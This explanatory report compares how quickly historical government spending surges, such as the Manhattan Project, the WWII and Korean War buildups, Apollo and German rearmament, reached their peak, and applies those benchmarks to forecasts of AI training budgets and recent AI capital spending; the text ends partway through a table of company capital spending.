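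In August 2022, Poland signed contracts with South Korea for tanks and howitzers, and it received the first that December. South Korea had kept its production lines running because it still faced a threat from North Korea. Many other European governments also had money to spend but bought from outside Europe because they thought European manufacturers would take too long. From the start of the war to June 2023, 78% of EU members' defense purchases went to suppliers outside the EU.

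By 2026 European manufacturers had more orders than they could fill. Rheinmetall's weapons and ammunition division had a backlog of €25.6 billion in September, about seven years of sales at its current pace, though this includes some expected orders under long-term agreements.

Expected demand still affects how much companies will build, because a plant can take three years to complete. The Polish newspaper that forecast two million shells a year also expected supply to exceed demand in the early 2030s, and new orders at Rheinmetall's division fell by 6% in the first nine months of 2026. Weak commitments probably explain much of Europe's delay in 2023 and 2024, while lost capacity better explains why American output stayed low after Congress had paid for more. Low demand also caused that loss of capacity, since Western industry shrank because governments had bought so little ammunition for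 thirty years.

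## How long each surge took to reach its peak

Germany was slow to spend its special defense fund, and earlier surges had similar delays. Spending took from 18 months to more than eight years to peak, depending on the case and the start date chosen.

### The cases compared

| Surge | Triggering event | Decision to fund | First large appropriation | Peak outlays | Share of GDP, base to peak | Time to peak | Points per year |
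|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | 1942, in stages | None of its own | Calendar 1944 | 0% to 0.4% | 4.9 years | 0.13 |
| Second World War | Germany invades France, May 1940 | May 1940 | June 1940, about $5 billion | Fiscal 1944 | 1.7% to 37.8% | 3.6 years | 9.0 |
| Korean War rearmament | North Korea invades, June 1950 | July 1950 | September 1950, $11.7 billion | Fiscal 1953 | 5.0% to 14.1% | 2.5 years | 3.0 |
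| Apollo (all of NASA) | Sputnik, October 1957 | May 1961 | Fiscal 1962, $1.8 billion | Fiscal 1966 | 0.14% to 0.79% | 8.2 years | 0.13 |
| German rearmament | Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | February 2022 | Mid-2022, €100 billion | Not yet reached | 1.5% to 2.1% (2024) | – | 0.3 so far |

Time to peak is measured from the triggering event to the middle of the peak year. Points per year are calculated from the base year instead, which is 1941 for the Manhattan Project and fiscal 1961 for NASA, just before large-scale funding began. The Soviet defense burden has no row because it rose slowly, without a clear trigger or peak.

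The shares for the Second World War and Korea are Treasury and White House budget office figures from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*. The full calculation for Korea is:

Time to peak: June 25, 1950 to January 1, 1953 (the middle of fiscal 1953) = 2.5 years

Points per year: (14.1 − 5.0) / (1953 − 1950) = 9.1 / 3 = 3.0

Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion, so it makes an unusually clean baseline. A later edition of the same table puts the 1953 share at 14.2%, which hardly changes the result. Switching to calendar years makes a larger difference, since in Hickman's figures the share rose by 3.9 points a year and peaked about six months earlier.

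The average speed of a surge also depends on which year is counted as its peak. In the Second World War, nearly the whole rise came by fiscal 1943, at almost 12 points a year. Including the next year, which added only 0.8 points, lowers the average to 9. Annual figures can also understate a short peak. Gosling reports that the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944, an annual rate of a little over 0.5% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the year as a whole.

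### Choosing the starting date

The starting date affects the time to peak more than any of these choices. The next table compares an early and a late start, both defensible, for each American case.

| Surge | Early start | Years to peak | Late start | Years to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 5.5 | Final approval, December 1942 | 1.5 |
| Second World War | Germany invades Poland, September 1939 | 4.3 | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 2.1 |
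| Korean War rearmament | News of the Soviet atomic test, September 1949 | 3.3 | China's main attack, November 1950 | 2.1 |
| Apollo | Sputnik, October 1957 | 8.2 | Kennedy's request, May 1961 | 4.6 |

Measured from the early start dates, the Manhattan Project took longer to peak than either military buildup, but measured from the late dates, it was the fastest of the four surges. Even the choice between Roosevelt's two approvals changes the result, from 2.5 years after his tentative approval in January 1942 to 1.5 years after the later one. The figure for the Korean War buildup changes least, because the invasion, Truman's request and the first large appropriation all came within about three months.

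A forecaster who assumes that officials are already convinced should measure the time to peak from the decision to fund. Otherwise, the forecast also has to include the time it takes to convince them, which ranged from days to years in these cases.

### Four stages of delay

The delay before outlays peak has four stages. Recognition lasts until leaders accept that they face a serious problem. The political decision stage lasts until they commit to a large program and find the money. Contracting lasts until agencies have chosen what to buy and signed the contracts. Production lasts until outlays peak. The stages overlap, so the lengths below are approximate.

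| Surge | Longest stage | What shortened the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Recognition, about 2 years | Hidden War Department money, wartime priority ratings, no pilot plants |
| Second World War | Production, about 3 years | The fall of France, factories already expanding for foreign orders |
| Korean War rearmament | Production, about 2 years | The invasion, plans based on NSC-68, idle plants from the last war |
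| Apollo | Production, including design, over 4 years | An existing rocket team and aerospace industry |
| German rearmament | Contracting, over 2 years | The invasion of Ukraine |

War mostly shortened the first two stages. Roosevelt asked Congress for more defense money on May 16, 1940, six days after Germany invaded France, and Truman announced his request 24 days after North Korea attacked. Einstein's letter, by contrast, described a weapon that might not work, and the government took about two years to become confident in it. Sputnik alarmed Americans immediately, but the decision to go to the Moon required another Soviet success and a new president, and came three and a half years later.

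Contracting adds a delay that is easy to overlook because the legislature has already acted. The economist Valerie Ramey notes in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks* (2011) that at the start of a big buildup of strategic weapons, the Pentagon spends at least several months deciding which weapons it needs, and then more time choosing its main contractors. Press reports she collected in *Defense News Shocks, 1889–2015* (2016) show such delays in both large American mobilizations. By early November 1940, officials had signed contracts for only $8 billion of the $15 billion that Congress had appropriated for defense. In March 1951, *Business Week* expected the Pentagon to need at least another month to explain to Congress how it would use the $60 billion Truman had requested. The services had also left so many projects unstarted that planners moved several billion dollars' worth into the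 next year.

Production was the longest stage in three of the five cases, probably because companies had so much to manufacture or build. According to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, defense spending on physical capital, such as weapons and buildings, rose from 0.9% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 30.4% in 1943. That was more than four-fifths of the rise in defense spending, and nearly all of the capital had to be newly made. During the Korean War, *Business Week* calculated in June 1951 that the military would need 30 months to do what it had planned to do in 24.

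Earlier preparation was the main way to shorten production. According to the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, the Manhattan Project benefited from controls that Congress first authorized in June 1940, two years before the Army took over construction. The project also saved time by skipping pilot plants, but Gosling writes that this caused intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting in the full-scale plants. NASA inherited a rocket team but still needed years to design and test machines that nobody had built before.

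### News before spending

Ramey studied these delays because they can distort estimates of how government spending affects the rest of the economy. Economists often look for changes that begin when spending rises, but they miss the first part of the response if people and companies react as soon as they hear about a buildup.

To determine when news of military spending emerged, Ramey read *Business Week* and several newspapers for forecasts of that spending from 1939 on. She mostly avoided government documents because some appeared late and officials sometimes deliberately understated the cost of military action. She then estimated how much each foreign crisis changed the total military spending that the public expected, valuing future dollars slightly less than present ones.

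For the second quarter of 1940, for example, the press had previously expected about $2 billion of defense spending in fiscal 1941. After the fall of France, it expected $5 billion that year and perhaps $10 billion in each of the next three. With future years discounted at 2.4%, Ramey calculates the news as:

3.0 + 9.8 + 9.5 + 9.3 = $31.6 billion

Almost all the news of the Korean War buildup arrived about two years before outlays peaked. Before the invasion, the press expected about $15 billion a year for defense and aid to allies. Ramey puts the news at $179 billion in the third quarter of 1950 and $124 billion in the fourth, assuming that people expected the buildup to last a decade. Together, these sums exceeded U.S. GDP in fiscal 1950. The next quarter added only $4 billion.

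A standard statistical method dates the Korean surge later. It predicts government spending from past economic data and treats any unexplained increase as a surprise. Ramey found that it shows a large surprise in early 1951, although by August 1950 *Business Week* had correctly forecast the rise through fiscal 1952. Across several military buildups, the dates she took from press reports helped predict the later "surprises", but not the other way around.

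Production also responds before outlays do. *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti and Sellemi, 2023) applied Ramey's approach to data from 1947 to 2015 and found that GDP rose immediately after military news, while government spending began to rise two quarters later.

Economists disagree about the reason. Ramey emphasizes that people who expect higher taxes feel poorer, so they work more and consume less before the government spends the money. Briganti and Sellemi think the main reason is the one Hickman gave for Korea, which is that unfinished weapons count as contractors' inventory until the government pays for them. They found that contracts come two to three quarters before payments on average. The inventory increase was concentrated in industries that sell heavily to the government, which supports their explanation. They also found that some companies built up inventory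 before winning contracts, but this effect was smaller.

Other researchers disagree about how much the news matters. Ben Zeev and Pappa (2017) identified military news statistically, as the changes that best explained defense spending over the next five years. They found that output, hours worked and defense contractors' stock returns all rose. But Rodríguez-López and Solis-Garcia (2018), in *Defense spending and fiscal multipliers*, estimated news shocks similar to Ramey's and found little effect from them in their model of the economy.

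The evidence also depends heavily on two wars. Ramey reports that her news series predicts very little if both the Second World War and Korea are left out. Briganti and Sellemi's inventory result is more robust, because their data begin after the Second World War and the result holds without Korea.

### Budget data as a signal

Outlays are a late signal of both the start and the end of a surge. In the surge that began in 1950, months of appropriations, contracts and early production came before outlays jumped. Outlays then kept rising in fiscal 1953, after Congress had begun to cut new budget authority.

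News comes much earlier but gives a poor estimate of size. The forecasts of June 1940 correctly predicted a large buildup, but they put spending in fiscal 1943 at $10 billion, and the actual figure was $63.8 billion. Official budgets were not much more accurate about future years. Roosevelt's January 1941 budget came within 2% of actual defense spending for the fiscal year then under way, but its figure for the following year was less than half of actual spending because the attack on Pearl Harbor came in between.

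Forecasts can also be too high. In January 1943 the press expected $100 billion of war spending in fiscal 1944, but the government spent $77.4 billion on defense, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same items. By then, production limited spending more than funding did.

Contract awards are probably the best compromise. They come later than news or appropriations, but they show that an agency has chosen what to buy and that a supplier has agreed to make it. They don't guarantee delivery either, since governments can cancel contracts and suppliers can accept more orders than they can fill.

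### What a handful of cases can support

In the four American cases, outlays peaked between one and a half and five years after the government committed to a large program. The time before that commitment varied much more. Larger surges did not take longer. The Second World War mobilization added 36 percentage points of GDP in less time after the decision to fund it than NASA took to add 0.65. The ability to build on existing factories and designs seems to have affected the speed more than the amount of money did.

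Leaders can make spending peak early by limiting it, so a short time to peak doesn't always mean a fast buildup. Truman did this in 1952 by stretching out rearmament, as did Congress and the White House by cutting NASA's budget before the first Moon landing.

The evidence for this pattern is also weak because the cases are few and not independent. The Manhattan Project used the controls and budgets of the wartime mobilization, and Korean War rearmament used factories left over from it. Forecasters choose these cases because the surges were large and famous, which makes a fast response look more typical than it is.

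Two lesser-known buildups that Ramey dates show a wider range. After the attack on an American barracks in Vietnam in February 1965, defense outlays took almost three years to peak, rising from 7.4% of GDP to 9.4% in fiscal 1968, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, outlays took more than six years to peak, rising from 4.6% of GDP in fiscal 1979 to 6.2% in 1986, or about 0.2 percentage points a year.

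Federal energy research is a more discouraging example. Its funding peaked in 1980, seven years after the Arab oil embargo, according to the Congressional Research Service, even though President Jimmy Carter had called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Lists of famous surges usually leave out weak responses like this one, as well as warnings that governments ignored, so they can't show how often a warning leads to a surge.

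## Why money runs ahead of real resources

Production caused the longest delay in most of these surges. A legislature can multiply an appropriation in a day, but a company that wants to double its output has to find space, order machines, train people and get more from its suppliers. Denain and Rivière, who studied how quickly companies could expand robot production, estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ilzetzki found a similar delay among wartime aircraft makers, whose spending on buildings turned into usable floor space about nine months later.

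The slowest supplier can hold back all the others. A humanoid robot, for example, needs precise gearboxes at its joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 robots a year, assuming robot makers buy the entire supply. Beyond that point, spending more on assembly plants would mostly raise gearbox prices until gearbox makers could expand.

An economy absorbs spending when it turns the money into additional real output. When a buyer spends more than the economy can absorb, the excess diverts goods from other buyers, raises prices or pays for orders that nobody can fill yet.

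### A quadrupled budget and a doubled supply

An example with invented numbers shows how large each of these effects can be. Suppose manufacturers make 900 machines a year and sell them for $1 million each, 600 to the government and 300 to private firms. The government then quadruples its budget from $600 million to $2.4 billion, while private firms still have $300 million to spend. With overtime and new equipment, the manufacturers can double their output to 1,800 machines within the year.

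If they sell to the highest bidder, the price rises until the two budgets together are just enough to buy every machine:

Price = ($2.4 billion + $0.3 billion) / 1,800 = $1.5 million

The government gets 1,600 machines, about 2.7 times as many as before, for four times the money. Private firms get 200.

Suppose the government fixes the price at $1 million and gives its own orders top priority. It can afford 2,400 machines, but only 1,800 exist. It gets all of those and has to wait for the other 600, while private firms get none.

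| Where the government's extra $1.8 billion goes | Highest bidder | Fixed price and priority |
|---|---|---|
| New output, at the old price | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Output diverted from private firms, at the old price | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Higher prices | $0.8 billion | – |
| Unfilled orders | – | $0.6 billion |

The economy absorbs half of the extra money in both cases. With price controls and priority ratings, the government gets 200 more machines for $600 million less, but private firms get none. Governments have mostly accepted this tradeoff in major wars.

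The fixed-price case also assumes that manufacturers will expand as much for $1 million a machine as for $1.5 million. They may not, since overtime and new equipment are expensive. During the Second World War, the American government dealt with this partly by paying for new plants itself. Priority ratings help only while few orders have the top rating.

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly production responds to price. It is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. In the highest-bidder case, output rose by 100% and the price by 50%, so the elasticity was 2.

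Elasticity depends heavily on how much time producers have. If the government's money arrived before they could expand at all, the elasticity would be zero and the price would triple to $3 million. The government would get 800 machines, and the 200 extra would all be machines that private firms would otherwise have bought. After several years, manufacturers might have enough factories to make 2,700 machines at the original price, and all the extra money would buy new output. A forecaster who converts a future AI budget into computing power at today's prices assumes that chip makers and power companies have had several years to expand.

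Real budgets sometimes grow this fast. For fiscal year 2027, the US Army asked to raise its missile spending from $8 billion to $36.6 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare*. The Space Force asked for 124% more than it had requested a year earlier. In testimony to Congress, the Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, said it had favored programs "with industrial capacity and personnel already in place". This is a sensible rule because such programs can absorb the most money in their first year, though a department defending a large request would be likely to say it had followed one like it. Congress had not passed the 2027 defense appropriations act by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

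### Delays by type of purchase

Even if Congress approved the whole $36.6 billion missile request, the Army would pay out only about $2.2 billion in the first year and a total of $14.6 billion by the end of the second, at the rates the Department of Defense expected in 2024. Payment rates for other purchases are very different.

| Type of spending | Paid in first year | Paid by end of second year |
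|---|---|---|
| Army military pay | 80% | 100% |
| Air Force research and development | 45% | 85% |
| Army operations and maintenance | 35% | 83% |
| Air Force aircraft | 10% | 34% |
| Army missiles | 6% | 40% |
| Navy ships | 3.5% | 26% |
| Army family housing construction | 2% | 7% |

The Navy expects to make its last payments for a new ship in the tenth year.

These delays are what the Pentagon expects. The 2026 version of Briganti and Sellemi's study, written with Gillian Brunet, an economist at Smith College, measured the actual delays. It compared defense budget authority, taken from federal budgets going back to 1938, with military spending in the national accounts from 1947 to 2019. Annual changes in spending most closely matched the previous year's changes in authority. Contracts rose and fell in the same year as authority, so most of the delay came after they were signed.

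The average delay is only one year because total defense spending includes pay, which is spent quickly. Contracts take much longer. Since 2000, half of the money in defense procurement contracts has gone to contracts lasting at least 5.4 years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, contract awards rose until fiscal year 2008, and procurement spending peaked about two years later.

Brunet, Briganti and Sellemi measure the delay before spending appears in the national accounts, which usually count an aircraft or missile when the contractor delivers it, so the delay to Treasury payments may differ somewhat. They also had no contract data for 1947 to 1950 and estimated it partly from aircraft workers' hours, which makes their estimates for the first months of the Korean War less certain.

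Britain had the same problem. Winston Churchill told Parliament in December 1951 that the government would not manage to spend the £1,250 million planned for defense that year. He added that he had never seen a munitions program that didn't fall behind its plans.

### New output or diverted output

Economists usually use the fiscal multiplier, the change in GDP for each extra dollar the government spends, to measure how much government spending adds to output. If the multiplier is 1, new output covers all the extra spending. If it is 0.6, new output covers 60 cents of each dollar, and the rest comes from private buyers buying less or from foreign suppliers.

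Studies that date military spending from the national accounts typically find multipliers of 0.5 to 0.8. Brunet, Briganti and Sellemi think these estimates are too low because they leave out the work contractors do before delivery. When the three researchers count from authorization instead, they get a multiplier of about 1.2 at first, falling toward 1 later. This would mean the economy absorbs military spending fully, on average.

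Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, are less optimistic about the first few years. Using 125 years of American data, they find a multiplier below 1 in the short run and above 1 in the long run. Military spending reduces private investment for about four years and increases it after that. They also find that an increase in public spending of 1% of GDP adds 0.15 percentage points a year to inflation, a small effect compared with the 16% rise in wholesale prices in the first year of the Korean War.

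Both studies estimate averages over many decades, including times when workers and factories were idle. A very large surge in spending at full employment would probably divert more resources from other uses, as the American surge did after Pearl Harbor.

### Production before and after demand shocks

In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Denain and Rivière tried to measure directly how much a sudden increase in demand speeds up production. They compared the annual multiple of output before and after several shocks. The last column below divides the multiple after each shock by the one before it.

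| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Video-piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

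By one estimate, demand shocks accelerated growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The range excludes synthetic rubber, which is above it, and drones, which are below it.

Synthetic rubber has the highest multiple in the table mainly because it started from almost nothing. The industry took four years to build, despite huge government funding and the urgency of the war. American tank production was probably growing quickly before the shock because it too started from almost nothing, so its acceleration of 1.7 is weak evidence of how an established industry would respond.

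The drone figures are also hard to interpret. Growth of 32% a year is too slow to match the rapid rise of drone production in Ukraine. The row may describe the whole drone market, which Denain and Rivière put at about 16 million in 2025. If so, it would greatly understate how fast the military part grew.

These cases probably make the results too optimistic for most industries. Governments in the Second World War could order whole industries to change what they made. The shell figure combines America and Europe, and American output alone grew much more slowly. But Denain and Rivière point out that demand for robots that could do most manual work might be far larger than demand in any of these cases, and that companies would have more capital and stronger reasons to remove bottlenecks.

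The method was also tested against a separate estimate based on factories and components. If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, historical growth rates would imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. The separate estimate put clearly achievable production at 1.5 to 3 million a year and plausible production at 5 to 10 million. This suggests that extrapolating from historical growth rates can overstate growth by a factor of two or more when a product needs new factories and scarce parts.

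### Productivity in crowded plants

Companies can also get more out of the workers and factories they already have. In a 2024 article, Ilzetzki studied this in American aircraft production during the Second World War. The military required monthly reports from every manufacturer, and the records cover 61 plants that made 83 models. They show the hours of work per aircraft, the floor space in use and the number of shifts.

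The main difficulty is that the military tended to order from the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so plants with more orders would have been more productive even if the orders did nothing to improve them. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each plant's model from the number of aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, that all the other production lines were making. Generals moved orders between these types for military reasons. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, which helped convince them that bombers needed fighter escorts.

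Ilzetzki found in the 2023 version of the study that an extra 1% of demand raised a plant's total factor productivity (its output for a given amount of labor and capital) by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were about twice as large in plants that had been using their capacity most heavily at the start of the war. Output per hour of work rose about 60% more in those plants.

Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by adding a shift, while a crowded one has more reason to change how it works. Aircraft makers had been building planes almost by hand, but during the war they moved to assembly lines with interchangeable parts, sent more work to subcontractors, and tried to reduce absenteeism. Even at the peak in late 1942, the median plant used only 52% of its round-the-clock capacity, compared with about 35% before and after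 the war.

Productivity still contributed less to the growth in aircraft production than additional workers and buildings did. The number of aircraft built each month grew about 3.5-fold after January 1942, while hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In Ilzetzki's 2021 slides, an extra 1% of demand raised productivity by only 0.2%. The heavily used plants were also older, so age might explain part of their larger gains. Ilzetzki tested for this in the appendix to the published article, but the result was inconclusive because predicted demand was too weakly related to actual demand. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that relationship, was 3, and economists usually want at least 10.

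### Productivity in manufacturing as a whole

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilization made American manufacturing less productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. In 1948 it was still about 10% below its 1941 level.

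In a passage quoted in a book review on the history website Bunk, Field blames the time factories lost to shortages and hoarding, and the sudden change in what they made. A company that had spent years learning to make cars had to learn to make an unfamiliar product. Field adds in a working paper that the skills companies gained in mass-producing munitions were of little use after 1945, because no later economy needed the same mix of goods.

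Wartime productivity is hard to measure because the government was buying products that had barely existed before. The fall in productivity from 1941 to 1948 is more reliable because it compares two years of mostly civilian production. Field's conclusion is still disputed, and *The economic consequences of US mobilization for the Second World War* names the economist Robert Gordon among the remaining skeptics.

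Ilzetzki and Field could both be right because they measure different things. Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another, which shows what extra orders did for a plant but not what mobilization did to manufacturing as a whole. Aircraft makers also had a strong claim on scarce materials, so some of their gains may have come from metal that idle factories were waiting for. Field's estimates include those factories. A government that concentrates on one industry may therefore get more output from it than the industry's existing capacity suggests, while making the rest of the economy less efficient.

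### Pandemic relief in 2020

The American response to the COVID-19 pandemic was much faster than any of these buildups because most of the money went to people and businesses as transfers, loans and grants. The largest relief law, which Congress passed in late March 2020, gave most adults up to $1,200 each. Within about ten weeks, the Internal Revenue Service had sent roughly 160 million payments worth about $270 billion, or more than 1% of GDP. Total federal outlays rose from about 21% of GDP in fiscal year 2019 to about 31% in 2020, a larger one-year increase than any during the Korean War buildup, though the fall in GDP accounted for a small part of the increase.

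A government can transfer money without building a factory. The tax agency already had bank details for many households, so it could pay them without choosing a product, negotiating a contract or waiting for delivery. Relief was slower where the government was less prepared to make payments. Many state unemployment offices, for example, took weeks or months to process claims. Hospitals were short of masks the same spring the checks went out, because manufacturers could not increase production as quickly as demand grew.

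The relief payments also left it to households to turn the money into goods and services. Families saved much of the money at first and later spent more on goods, while the pandemic was still disrupting factories and ports. The consumer price index that the Department of Defense uses rose by 3.7% in fiscal year 2021 and 8.6% in 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this inflation came from relief spending and how much from disrupted supply and higher energy prices.

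## What the benchmarks imply for AI budgets

Forecasters began using the Manhattan Project's and Apollo's shares of GDP as benchmarks for AI spending in 2020, when a leading AI model cost only about $12 million to train. By 2026, a few American technology companies were spending a larger share of GDP on AI than either program had at its peak. A government would now need a budget closer to that of the Korean War buildup to change the pace of AI spending dramatically, and the chip and power industries could not absorb that much at once.

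### Forecasts from 2020 to 2023

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked when a government could greatly speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. They argued that it depends on how easily researchers can divide the remaining work among many teams. They wrote that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and still probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to build. They argued that a state might "sprint" to AGI once researchers had a clear plan.

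Levin and Maas took 0.4% of GDP, then about $80 billion a year, as the rough size of such a sprint. This was five times the projected annual cost of the F-35 fighter program. They judged such spending "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", which was reasonable when no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year.

Also in 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She assumed that the most anyone would spend on computing to train a single model would be $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, with a maximum of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

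Cotra based this maximum on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to passages quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the total for Apollo's four peak years at 3.6%. Both figures look too high. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of 1944 GDP in total, and all of NASA's spending in its four biggest years added up to less than 3% of a year's GDP. Neither program reached 1% of GDP in a single year, so Cotra's maximum was a generous round number.

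A 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower numbers. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar notes that developers had passed this by 2023. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million. That is about half of Cotra's figure for 2025 but 14 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

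Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of mental work to automating all of it. The model includes a "wake-up", when investors and governments recognize AI's importance and spending starts to grow faster. Davidson placed it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of the economy's mental tasks, and made these assumptions about what would follow:

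- World spending on computing doubles about every three years, or grows by about 22% a year.
- The fraction of the world's computing that goes to the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Davidson also gives this as a growth rate of 72%, which is closer to doubling.
- Spending on research into better chips grows by 17% a year.
- The largest training run costs at most about 1% of world GDP.

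The 22% rate is based on wartime munitions production, the chip industry's recent revenue growth, and the time needed to build a chip factory. It is far slower than growth during a wartime surge, such as when American munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943.

Large technology companies have increased their spending faster than Davidson expected even after wake-up, and they have done so without a war or a government program. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and forecasts from early 2026 implied a further 98% rise that year. Davidson's rate covers computing worldwide, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

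### One training run or a whole program

These forecasts draw on the same few historical cases but apply them to different things. The last column below uses Wachter and Wachter's projection that American GDP will be $31.5 trillion in 2026.

| Forecast | What the amount pays for | Share | In the 2026 economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas | One government program, per year | 0.4% of US GDP | $126 billion |
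| Cotra | Computing for one training run, at most | 1% of US GDP | $315 billion |
| Davidson | Computing for one training run, at most | 1% of world GDP | over $1 trillion |
| Berg and Ho | One national project's computing, per year | 0.4% to 0.8% of US GDP | $126 to $252 billion |

The difference between a run and a program is larger than the table suggests, because a training run uses its chips for only part of their lives. If a government spends $126 billion on chips that last four years, a 100-day training run on all of them uses about 7% of their life and so costs only about $9 billion. By the same calculation, a run costing $315 billion, Cotra's maximum, would need about $4.6 trillion worth of chips. Her limit on one run would therefore allow an industry many times the size of Levin and Maas's sprint.

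None of these figures limits total AI investment. A country could have several programs at once, each with its own training runs, and most of its chips could be serving customers instead of training new models.

### An AI Manhattan Project by the end of 2027

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could train if it pooled its AI computing in one national project. They converted the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP to $122 billion a year and NASA's 0.8% to $244 billion. They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of 2e29 operations by the end of 2027. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that used to train Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote.

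They reached this figure by two routes. One starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that 80% would go to hardware and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. In first-year prices, the hardware budget is then:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion = $779 billion

A dollar bought about 22 billion operations per second, or 2.2e10, so this hardware could in theory perform 1.7e22 operations per second. In practice chips reach about 40% of their maximum speed during training, but they run twice as fast if they use less precise, 8-bit numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

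1.7e22 × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 million = 1.2e29 operations

The Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much.

The other route extrapolates sales by Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, and that these could perform 3e29 operations in 100 days. The 3e29 figure looks somewhat high. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second, so the 40% and 8-bit assumptions from the first route would give about 1.9e29, which is very close to their headline figure.

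The timing is less convincing. Three full years of spending fit before the end of 2027 only if the project began in January 2025, six months before Berg and Ho published. Without the 2025 money, the first route gives about 9e28. The project would also have to install all its chips before the 100-day run began.

Their power estimate is probably also too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. Power companies, they noted, already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. But they seem to have cut the power requirement to 40% because the chips would run at 40% of their maximum speed, and a chip at that speed still draws most of its full power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips, equal to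 15 million H100s, needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

### What has happened since

The chips have arrived about as quickly as Berg and Ho expected, or faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the January 2026 stock would reach nearly 40 million H100-equivalents by January 2027, not all of them in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s.

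Training runs have grown much less. The largest run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 operations. Newer models may have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a run of 2e29 operations would happen in early 2029, more than a year after the date for a national project.

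No single site will be large enough for a national project by the end of 2027. The largest planned for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That comes to about 1.6e28 operations in 100 days, or 3.1e28 with 8-bit numbers. A national project would have to link at least six such sites.

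The remaining difference is mostly organizational. Several companies own the chips and divide them among training, experiments and customers. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling America's chips, without buying any more, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing. No government has tried this. Berg and Ho also warned that, even with more chips, developers would need time for trial runs before a very large one.

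### Private spending passes the Manhattan and Apollo shares

The table below combines Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2025 with the companies' October 2026 guidance, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. The shares use the midpoint of each range.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 ($bn) | Guidance for 2026 ($bn) | 2026 share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 220 | 0.70% |
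| Alphabet (Google) | 91 | 195–205 | 0.63% |
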